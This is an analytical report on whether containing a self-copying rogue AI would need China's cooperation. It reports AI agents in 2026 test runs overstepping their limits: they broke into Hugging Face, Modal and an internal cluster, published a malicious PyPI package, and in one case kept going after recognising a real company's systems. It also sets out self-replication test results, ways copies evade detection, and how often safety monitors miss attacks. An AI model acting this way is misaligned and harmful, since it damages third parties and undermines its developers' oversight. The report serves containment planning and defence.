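# Whether containing a rapidly spreading AI system would require cooperation with China

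## What a spreading AI system is, and what cooperation could mean

A rapidly spreading AI system would be one that copies itself from computer to computer without its developers' permission, faster than people can find and remove the copies. The scenario is still hypothetical. The computers that could run such a system are in many countries, and one country's authorities generally have no legal power to switch off machines in another, so shutting down copies in a Chinese data centre would be up to Chinese authorities. Whether other countries could contain the system without China's help depends heavily on what counts as containment and what kind of help is meant.

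### Loss of control, copies and containment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", wording that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) retains. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents the 2025 definition alongside the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers any risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that its developer could not shut down for one afternoon might fall under the European definition,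 but it would not meet the 2026 one if regaining control was not extremely costly. The 2026 definition fits better here because it excludes systems that one government could easily bring back under control by itself.

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend, whether or not it is malicious.

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. In this report, a copy is one running instance of the system with its own access to the weights, and a host is a computer, or group of computers, able to run a copy. A thousand instances that depend on weights held by one company stop when that company stops serving them, but a thousand copies on separate hosts would keep running because each has its own access to the weights.

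Containment means stopping further spread and harm, even if some copies survive. Eradication means removing every copy, including stored ones that somebody could restart. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes nearly the same distinction, between containment and "threat neutralization", and accepts that a rogue system may survive the containment stage as long as it cannot operate freely. Gruetzemacher adds that lifting the restrictions while the threat persists "resets the clock", so containment without eradication takes continuing effort.

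Suppression is the more modest goal of keeping copies rare in one country while they persist elsewhere. A US government that had removed the copies from American data centres while others kept running abroad would have achieved suppression, though it would probably be tempted to call this containment.

### The incidents of July 2026

These distinctions became practical in July 2026, when two companies disclosed incidents. The larger one began at OpenAI, which was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The tests ran in an environment meant to be closed, with some of the usual safeguards off. From 8 July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) reached the public internet and looked for ways to pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets.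 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

According to the technical report that OpenAI released with that account, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and used someone's account at another company for storage. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI.

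*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. None of the 1,200 was a copy in the sense defined above. OpenAI had launched all of them, and more joined on 10 and 11 July because it started more test runs. The company's accounts describe stolen credentials, data and source code, but no model weights leaving the company.

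Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems without knowing where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the company had closed the points of entry, rebuilt the compromised machines and begun replacing credentials, but still did not know which model had powered the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's staff linked the attack to the agents on 20 July, after an internal alert the day before led them to Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

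Attribution, meaning working out who or what caused an incident and whether anyone intended it, took nine days from the start of the break-in, even though the two companies were on good terms and one of them had the agents' records on its own machines. OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. By its own account, in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet against the rules.

OpenAI first stopped the test runs. By 23 July it had also stopped all work involving that family of models and locked up the weights. On 25 July it ended training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

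Anthropic's case came to light because of OpenAI's. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, at three organisations in all. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm. In the incident Anthropic considers most serious, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's production data. In another, a model scanned about 9,000 targets, compromised one company's application, and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

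The remaining incident looks most like spreading. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to go further into its infrastructure. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

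The malicious code spread quickly, reaching 15 systems in an hour, but none of them hosted the model. Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself, meaning copy its own weights out, in any of the incidents.

So neither incident was a global self-spreading event, and neither meets the 2026 definition of loss of control, since each company could halt its own models. The word "rogue" is more contested. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that it fits OpenAI's case if it means behaviour far beyond what the company intended, rather than a model forming malicious goals. Live Science rejected the label. By the behavioural definition used here, OpenAI's agents were rogue for about eleven days. Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the model that stopped,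 but rather generous for the one that recognised that the systems belonged to a real company and carried on.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, at the UK AI Security Institute.

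July was manageable because each developer could still shut its system down. A system running across many computers has "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. If OpenAI's agents had set up copies on outside hosts, locking the weights on 23 July would not have affected those copies. Developers have no such control over open-weight models, because they cannot withdraw weights that anyone can download and run. OpenAI expects outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

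### Levels of cooperation

"Cooperation with China" covers arrangements that vary greatly in what they require of each government. The lowest level is no cooperation at all, as when Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

Notification is one government telling another that an incident is under way. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, and later the same month Washington and Beijing announced an incident channel of roughly this kind. A notification can contain very little information. A government told that a system has escaped knows to start looking, but may not know what to look for.

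Technical sharing fills that gap by giving others what they need to recognise and remove copies, such as signatures (telltale traces in files or network traffic) or details of the model. Anthropic did this on a small scale when it gave the PyPI team the indicators from its incident. Sharing between governments would be more delicate, because details that help a defender identify a model may also help a competitor understand it.

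With parallel action, each country cleans up its own territory and there is no common plan. This can succeed, but one country's success does not solve another's problem. The July incident is an example with companies in place of countries. While Hugging Face was rebuilding its machines, OpenAI still had agents running and was unaware of any connection. Hugging Face's clean-up worked on its own machines, but agents remained active at the source until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had published its account.

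Joint action means acting to a common plan and timetable. No government has done this for a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher proposes simultaneous shutdowns in several jurisdictions, under protocols that governments would negotiate beforehand. Timing matters because if one country shuts down its hosts on Monday and another on Thursday, copies may have moved back into the first country in the meantime.

Each level of cooperation does not always depend on the ones before it. Two governments could take parallel action, each clearing its own networks, without communicating, although some notification would help. Joint action is hard to imagine without both notification and technical sharing.

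### Three claims about Chinese help

The weakest claim, and an easy one to believe, is that Chinese help would make the clean-up faster, cheaper or more thorough. Using Chinese technology is different from getting Chinese help. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so its staff ran an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware and did in hours what would usually take days. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, a Beijing company. Hugging Face did not need any Chinese official's agreement to use it.

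The claim that containment would require Chinese help is much stronger. It means that without that help, copies would go on spreading or doing harm whatever everyone else did. Gruetzemacher comes close to this claim in calling international coordination "essential" for containing distributed systems that cross borders, but the paper asserts the point more than it argues for it, and leaves geopolitics out of its scope. It also names an alternative, "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". Coordination is therefore essential only if acting on foreign territory without permission is ruled out or would not work. That may well be true against a nuclear-armed state, but it is a further premise that needs its own defence.

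The claim that eradication would require Chinese help is easier to defend, because eradication fails if a single stored copy survives. Gruetzemacher describes a rogue system that hides its weights in pieces across consumer devices and restarts when it detects that restrictions are easing. Even OpenAI, searching only its own computers, found a leftover version of its model on 29 July. If a copy were stored on a disk in Shenzhen, someone able to search that disk would have to find it. Full Chinese help might still not be enough, because disks everywhere else would have to be searched too.

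Anything necessary for containment is also necessary for eradication, because nobody can remove every copy of a system that is still spreading. But eradication may require more than containment does. Even a convincing argument that copies could lie hidden on Chinese machines would support the claim that eradication requires cooperation with China, but not settle whether containment does.

Containment could require Chinese action without requiring an agreement with China, because Beijing might remove the system from Chinese data centres for its own reasons. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI causing nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

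Cooperating on containment is a separate question from whether the United States and China should slow AI development together. The Center for American Progress mostly means the latter by "pacing the frontier", though its paper proposes the red phone and talks on pacing as parts of one package. A slowdown is meant to make an escape less likely, while containment deals with an escape that has already happened. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's objection to a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", concerns a rival who gains by carrying on. It has much less force against a warning call, because the caller gives up no lead by making one. A government could consistently refuse to slow down and still want the red phone, and one that favoured a slowdown would still need a plan in case a system escaped.

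## How copies spread across borders, and when one country's clean-up is enough

An escaped system would keep spreading as long as new copies started up faster than people removed them. It would need a model's weights, hosts able to run them, money or stolen access to get onto those hosts, and enough time before anyone noticed it. It could find all of these in many countries, but each government can remove copies only on its own territory. Whether one country's clean-up is enough therefore depends on how fast copies spread and how fast each country removes them.

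### What a system needs in order to spread

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described this threat in 2024 as "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown on their own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the result as a self-sustaining population that keeps running after its original task ends.

A model cannot normally read its own weights, but Hintze (2026) notes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that an agent with command-line access could copy the file that holds them. Such copies are exact and take few resources to make. Hintze also tested a harder method, having a model train its own successor. This worked for tiny models but remains technically and economically infeasible for a large one. So a closed model can spread copies of itself only if its weights file gets out, which depends mostly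 on the developer's security.

An agent could also multiply without its own weights. According to *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), it could run more agents on stolen API keys (the credentials customers use to access a company's model), recruit AI systems that are already running, or hack into computers and install an open-weight model there. Agents on stolen keys stop when the company cancels the keys, but an installed open-weight model is a full copy that doesn't depend on a company's keys.

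In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told agents to break into a server and install a working model on it. Most of the successful agents sent the weights from the machine they already occupied, a transfer of about 119 gigabytes for the largest model. A few downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead, though nobody had suggested it. A system could therefore spread to a new country by sending little more than a set of instructions and then downloading the weights from a public site. A defender watching for large files leaving infected machines would miss this.

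Money is a fairly low barrier. By Air and colleagues' figures, the hardware for their largest model rents for $5–8 an hour and the hardware for the smaller ones for $1–2, so a small copy that earned $50 a day could cover its rent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls an agent self-funded once its expected revenue covers its running costs, and argues that an agent able to move between providers would be hard for any one of them to shut down. Agents could also avoid paying rent by hijacking other people's computers, as criminals already do to mine cryptocurrency. A provider can close the customer account behind a rented machine, but on a hacked machine someone has to notice the intruder first.

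Detection can take a long time. In the Palisade experiments each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry figure that Air and colleagues cite. A spreading system leaves signs, such as large transfers, odd patterns of chip use and network scanning, but ordinary AI work produces some of these too. The victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing.

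### Tests of self-copying

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests the separate skills an AI system needs to copy itself, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and staying installed. The institute thought they were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions, where an agent has to complete all the steps in sequence without being caught.

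The Palisade tests of May 2026 combined the steps. A run counted as a success only if the agent broke into the server and left a model there that answered requests. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Released | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
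| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open-weight | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open-weight | 33% |

The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. Their scores therefore measure how well a strong closed model can spread an open one, and don't show whether Claude could get out of Anthropic. In one trial, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes it spread to the United States, then Finland, then India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. Crossing a border added no technical difficulty, but clearing all four machines would have involved the authorities of four countries.

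These were easy targets. Each server had a suitable chip, no further defences and one simple flaw, and the researchers told the agents where to find it. Air and colleagues did not test whether agents could find powerful servers that are both reachable and hackable, which they expect would be the main bottleneck in the real world. The July break-in at Hugging Face provides some evidence on this, though the agents installed no copies there. Developers have also released stronger models since March, so current models would probably score higher than those in the table.

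To spread, a system must try to copy itself as well as be able to. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no model attempt this spontaneously. That is reassuring about models acting on their own, but less so about models used by someone who wants to create a worm, because the Palisade agents needed only a prompt to copy themselves. AI companies have also relaxed their rules on this ability. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy no longer lists autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

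### Where the hosts are

Most AI computing power is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is there and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, gives 78% for the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% when measured by number of chips, because it relies more on weaker ones. For hosting copies, the number of chips may matter more than their computing power, since a slow chip can still run a model if it has enough memory.

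China's ten per cent of the world's AI computing capacity would be plenty for a rogue AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, so China's share would be around 1.7 million. Palisade's largest model ran on two H100s, so ten thousand copies of it would need 20,000, or little more than 1% of China's capacity.

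Some of that capacity would be hard to locate from outside. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves those chips out of its finding that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain because hidden data centres may be difficult to detect, but this method loses track of smuggled chips.

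A few companies own most of the AI hardware in the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, although not all of it is on American soil. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the leading AI developers use less than half of the world total, so most of the hardware that could host a copy is owned or used by someone with less experience of watching for a rogue model. The amount of hardware also keeps growing, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

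An escaped frontier model would mostly need data centres to run. Hintze argues that current large models need so much computing power that their covert spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Smaller models need much less. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that reached four countries, ran on one data-centre chip, and Air and colleagues note that it is small enough for a top consumer graphics card. An office laptop could not run it, but many gaming computers might. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of modestly capable agents, spread over cloud servers and consumer devices, that together would be very hard to eradicate. The most dangerous escaped system may therefore not be the most widespread one, and a frontier model could start such a swarm by installing smaller models on machines that cannot run it.

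### A two-region model

A small model, in which all the numbers are invented, illustrates how these factors interact. Region A, say the United States, cleans up vigorously. Region B, which could be China or anywhere else outside Washington's authority, does less. The letters A and B also stand for the number of copies in each region. Every copy starts new copies in its own region at a rate r per day and in the other region at a rate m. Defenders remove copies at rates c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, where a rate of 1.0 means a copy lasts one day on average.

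$$\frac{dA}{dt} = (r - c_A)A + mB \qquad\qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = (r - c_B)B + mA$$

The copies die out in both regions only if c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> each exceed r and

$$(c_A - r)(c_B - r) > m^2.$$

Each region has to remove copies faster than they multiply locally, and the two margins together have to be large enough to offset the copies the regions send each other.

Let r be 0.5, so a copy produces another every two days. This is far slower than in the Palisade tests because it allows for time spent looking for targets. Let c<sub>A</sub> be 1.0, c<sub>B</sub> 0.2 and m 0.001. On its own, region A would halve its copies about every day and a half. Region B's copies double about every 2.3 days whatever A does, because B's defenders remove copies less than half as fast as new ones appear.

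As the number of copies in B grows, more of them spread to A. After a while, the number in A also doubles every 2.3 days, with roughly one copy in A for every 800 in B. The number in A stabilizes only when B's stops growing. If B levels off at 10,000 copies, perhaps because suitable hosts run out, ten new copies a day reach A, and A settles at about 20.

Country A has suppressed the system successfully if it has 20 copies while B has 10,000, and its government might be satisfied with that. But A would have to keep up the effort indefinitely. If its removal rate fell to B's 0.2, its 20 copies would become 10,000 in about two and a half weeks. A also would not have contained the system, because the 10,000 copies in B could still attack A's hospitals or banks over the internet.

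Region A can reduce its own population of copies by letting fewer in. Halving m would halve that population to ten. An internet shutdown between the regions would be a way to limit entry, as countries tried to do with travel restrictions against COVID-19 in 2020, but it would not slow the growth in B.

If c<sub>B</sub> rises to 0.6, both populations die out. Parallel action is enough, without a common plan or any communication between the two governments. Region B only has to exceed 0.5, even if that falls short of A's effort. The decline is slow, with B's copies halving about once a week, so 10,000 of them take around three months to disappear. If B manages only 0.4, the copies survive but double every seven days instead of every 2.3, so an inadequate effort still delays their spread.

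Eradicating the copies thus requires enough removal in both regions, but one country may be able to suppress them at home even if the other removes too few. The same is true with more regions, because any region where copies multiply faster than defenders remove them can keep reseeding the rest. This applies to every country, not just China, so even thorough Chinese action would not be enough if a third country did nothing. But China probably has more hosts than any other country outside the United States, which gives copies more room to grow there.

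If copies were spread around the world in proportion to computing power, 72% of them would be in the United States. Even if the United States removed all of these overnight, the remaining 28% would grow back to the original number in a little over four days at region B's growth rate, if they found enough hosts elsewhere.

One country's clean-up can be enough if it starts early. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a system has become independent but doesn't yet have backup infrastructure. Using the same invented rates, suppose that a single copy escapes in region A and nobody removes any copies until a set day, when a clean-up begins at a rate of 1.0. If the clean-up starts on day 5, A's outbreak will seed an average of 0.05 copies abroad before it ends, so B will very probably never have a problem. The average rises to 0.6 if the clean-up starts on day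 10, and to 4.4 if it starts on day 14. Air and colleagues quote a median detection time of ten days, and with a delay that long, whether A could contain the system alone would depend on luck.

### What the model leaves out

The equations leave out stored copies, because an inactive file does not spread or produce activity that could be noticed. But if stored copies in B restarted at a rate of one a day, B would settle at about ten running copies instead of reaching zero, even with c<sub>B</sub> at 0.6. Leftover copies are a familiar problem with ordinary malware. Infections by the Conficker worm, for example, lasted long after the main clean-up.

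The example accounts for limited hardware only through B's ceiling of 10,000. In reality, hosts would grow scarcer well before that point, slowing the spread and favouring the defenders. Owners might also patch the flaws that let copies in. Crawley and Tanaka model a single population and likewise assume that computing power and credentials never become scarce and that the share of agents lost stays constant. They note that a larger population might face more detection.

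Their main result concerns cooperation between agents, which the two-region model also omits. If each agent tries to add new ones by itself, growth depends only on how capable each agent is. The population grows when the chance of success, multiplied by the number of agents that a success adds per existing agent, exceeds the share lost in the same period. If a success adds one agent per existing agent and a fifth of the population is lost each round, the chance of success has to be above 20%. If the agents collaborate, the chance of success rises with their number, so there is a critical population size below which the group shrinks and above which it grows.

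A critical population size, below which the copies die out, could help a country acting alone or hurt it badly. If the worldwide population were only somewhat above that size, a thorough American clean-up could push it below, and the copies in China would dwindle without any extra effort by the Chinese authorities. If the survivors abroad were still above the critical size, they would keep growing, and they could share what they learned with the copies in the United States, making American defences less effective. Nobody knows the critical size for any real system. Crawley and Tanaka describe their work as a toy theory and propose measuring the critical size by releasing gradually larger groups of agents in controlled environments.

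The fixed rates also leave out learning by either side. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, which ends once people break the connections driving it, from the adversarial kind, in which the system works against every measure. An adversarial system would move copies towards whichever country removed them most slowly, so more would flow from A to B than the single rate m allows. It could also vary its methods. The Palisade agents moved files in several ways and set up each copy differently, even without any instruction to hide. But Hintze points out that a model that copies its weights perfectly cannot evolve as a virus does, because there are no mutations for selection to act on. Any new methods would have to come from the system's own reasoning, or from a better model that it found and installed. Defenders learn too, and might remove copies much faster once they had a reliable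 signature.

Clean-ups that are strong enough on average can still fail if they are badly timed. Suppose each region can manage a month of removal at 1.0, then a month at 0.2 while its staff recover and its businesses reconnect. The average is 0.6, which was enough when B kept it up steadily. If both regions run their campaigns in the same months, the number of copies falls by a factor of nearly 400 every two months. If they take turns, copies multiply in the resting region and spread back to the one that has just finished its campaign, and the total rises about twentyfold a month as long as hosts remain available. Two governments acting in parallel could fail in this way even if they worked equally hard, so they would at least need to tell each other their dates.

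## What the United States and its allies could do without China

The United States has the most control over machines on its own soil, which include most of the world's AI hardware. It does not need China's approval to shut them down. Its control is weaker when a machine's owner refuses to help, weaker still over networks that cross borders, and almost nonexistent over computers inside China.

### Switching copies off at home

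The least drastic measure is for a developer to stop its own model. OpenAI rebuilt its system for stopping its models after the July break-ins. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass anything suspicious to stronger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

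OpenAI is also working on a way to end test runs automatically when nobody answers the page. It estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the agents' behaviour closely, so it may overstate how well the system works. Still, the system is about fast enough for the threat. If the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, an AI that escaped at the start could have made one to three further copies at the pace of the Palisade tests, which is few enough to track down one by one.

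Monitors can also miss attacks. Axios reports in its September 2026 survey of kill switches that Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Half of the attacks evaded the monitor in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

Salesforce, a business software company, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator stop a single request, one agent or a company's whole account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This should work well on an agent that depends on a company's credentials, but it would do little to a copy running from its own weights on a rented machine.

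Once copies of an AI system run on other people's hardware, someone other than its developer has to act. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes six steps that Americans could take at home, ending with the most costly and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
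| Disconnecting it and cancelling its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Forcing network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data-centre landlords | One missed connection may be enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
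| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses hardware abroad |

Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut a data centre's power quickly. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. If a private firm refused to act, officials would realistically have to seek a court order, which takes time.

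In one scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts an agent for cyber operations and runs it on leased hardware. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending the firm false logs. The developer of the underlying model has no control over the adapted version. Although the scenario involves nothing outside the United States, the American authorities would still struggle to stop the agent in time.

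Policymakers in Congress and California have proposed requiring AI kill switches, and some of the proposals would let officials order their use. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) add in *AI Kill Switches* that whoever gives the order has to know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, they expect that stopping it might take several broad shutdowns and more coordination between the people carrying them out.

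Allies would need powers of their own, because American orders do not bind a data centre in London. The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created*).

### Filtering traffic at the border

American network operators could also try to keep copies out by filtering traffic, which can mean blocking a single address or cutting the connections between many networks.

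Narrow filtering requires knowing which traffic to block, and a new copy's traffic may not stand out if it gets its weights from a public website, as a few did in the Palisade tests. Copies in China could also send their traffic through a third country. Broad filtering would catch more of this traffic, but it would also cut off businesses, families and the people trying to coordinate a response.

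Filtering would be more useful alongside a vigorous clean-up than in place of one, because it does nothing to slow growth abroad.

### The case for resilience

Governments can also make power grids, banks and hospitals harder to break into and quicker to restore. This appeals to people who doubt that Washington and Beijing will agree on much, because a hospital's defences work the same way whether the copy of the AI system attacking it runs in Ohio or Shenzhen.

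In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life. A country's net gains from AI would then depend on how much damage it suffered, and a country that managed the risks well could overtake one that had built advanced AI first. Jackson thinks resilience matters more when incidents spread more easily.

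*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, applies similar thinking to the race for artificial general intelligence. It recommends that the United States prepare to ride out the transition safely, whatever course it takes, instead of concentrating on winning the race or slowing it down. Neither work addresses the choice between resilience and an agreement with China on rogue AI, but both support starting with measures at home, which the United States can take without anyone else's consent.

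Gruetzemacher makes the most direct case for resilience against loss of control, and distinguishes two kinds. The first keeps humans physically able to stop an AI system, however clever it is. For example, robots could stop working unless human-controlled infrastructure regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could have manual shutdown controls that no hacker can override. The second limits the harm done by the shutdown itself, for instance by securing supplies of food and medicine. This may matter a great deal to a country acting alone, because a president who expects a network shutdown to empty the supermarkets will put off ordering one while the AI system's copies multiply.

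Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, reject the idea that a superintelligent system would be nearly omnipotent, because physics and the limits of computation would still constrain it. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, points out that if they are right and hardening could stop a superintelligence, it would also stop one controlled by a rogue state or a power-hungry company, and even open-weight models would no longer threaten human survival. Chinese cooperation would then matter much less, because copies in China could do little damage elsewhere.

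No country has defences like that, and the agents behind the July break-ins were well short of superintelligence. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes firewalls and malware detection as essential but possibly insufficient, and warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

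Hardening also doesn't stop a copy that pays for the computers it runs on, and some harms would bypass a hardened American network. If a copy in a country with lax laboratory rules persuaded someone there to make a dangerous pathogen, the disease could reach the United States by plane. Gruetzemacher concedes that many resilience measures may have a limited effect unless countries adopt them worldwide. Jackson's argument concerns frequent accidents that fall well short of a national catastrophe, and it is most convincing for those. If a system could cause a catastrophe from abroad, resilience at home would save lives and allow more time to respond, but it wouldn't stop the system from spreading.

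### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) examines three measures that might work globally and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres.

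The first option is to shut down the internet. The United States has the most leverage over the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate the root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so in principle the US government and three friendly governments could switch off all the root servers.

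Disrupting the domain name system would have a slow and perhaps slight effect. Many networks store the records they need, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem", and a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly.

Stopping the traffic itself would be harder, because the US government would need to control nearly all the large companies that carry traffic between networks, and Vermeer thinks most of them are outside the United States. Controlling only the American ones might be enough to isolate the United States from the rest of the world, which would be the most extreme form of the border filter.

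The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, besides private links and satellites. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect all of it in any useful time, though disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Vermeer's examples of the busiest exchange points are in Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, so a group of friendly countries could do much of this without China's cooperation. But traffic inside China would keep flowing, and copies of the AI system there could keep spreading from one Chinese host to another.

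All of these shutdowns would disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services. They would also leave the copies in place, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

The second measure is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. By Vermeer's rough estimate, one detonation would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100, and China is somewhat larger.

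Nobody knows how much hardware an electromagnetic pulse would destroy. Ordinary building materials weaken it considerably, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people would need it to fight whatever survived. Vermeer also warns that other nuclear powers would take the detonations for a pre-emptive strike unless the United States had communicated its intentions and they believed it. The United States would therefore have to convince China of its intentions before using a measure it could otherwise carry out alone. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option.

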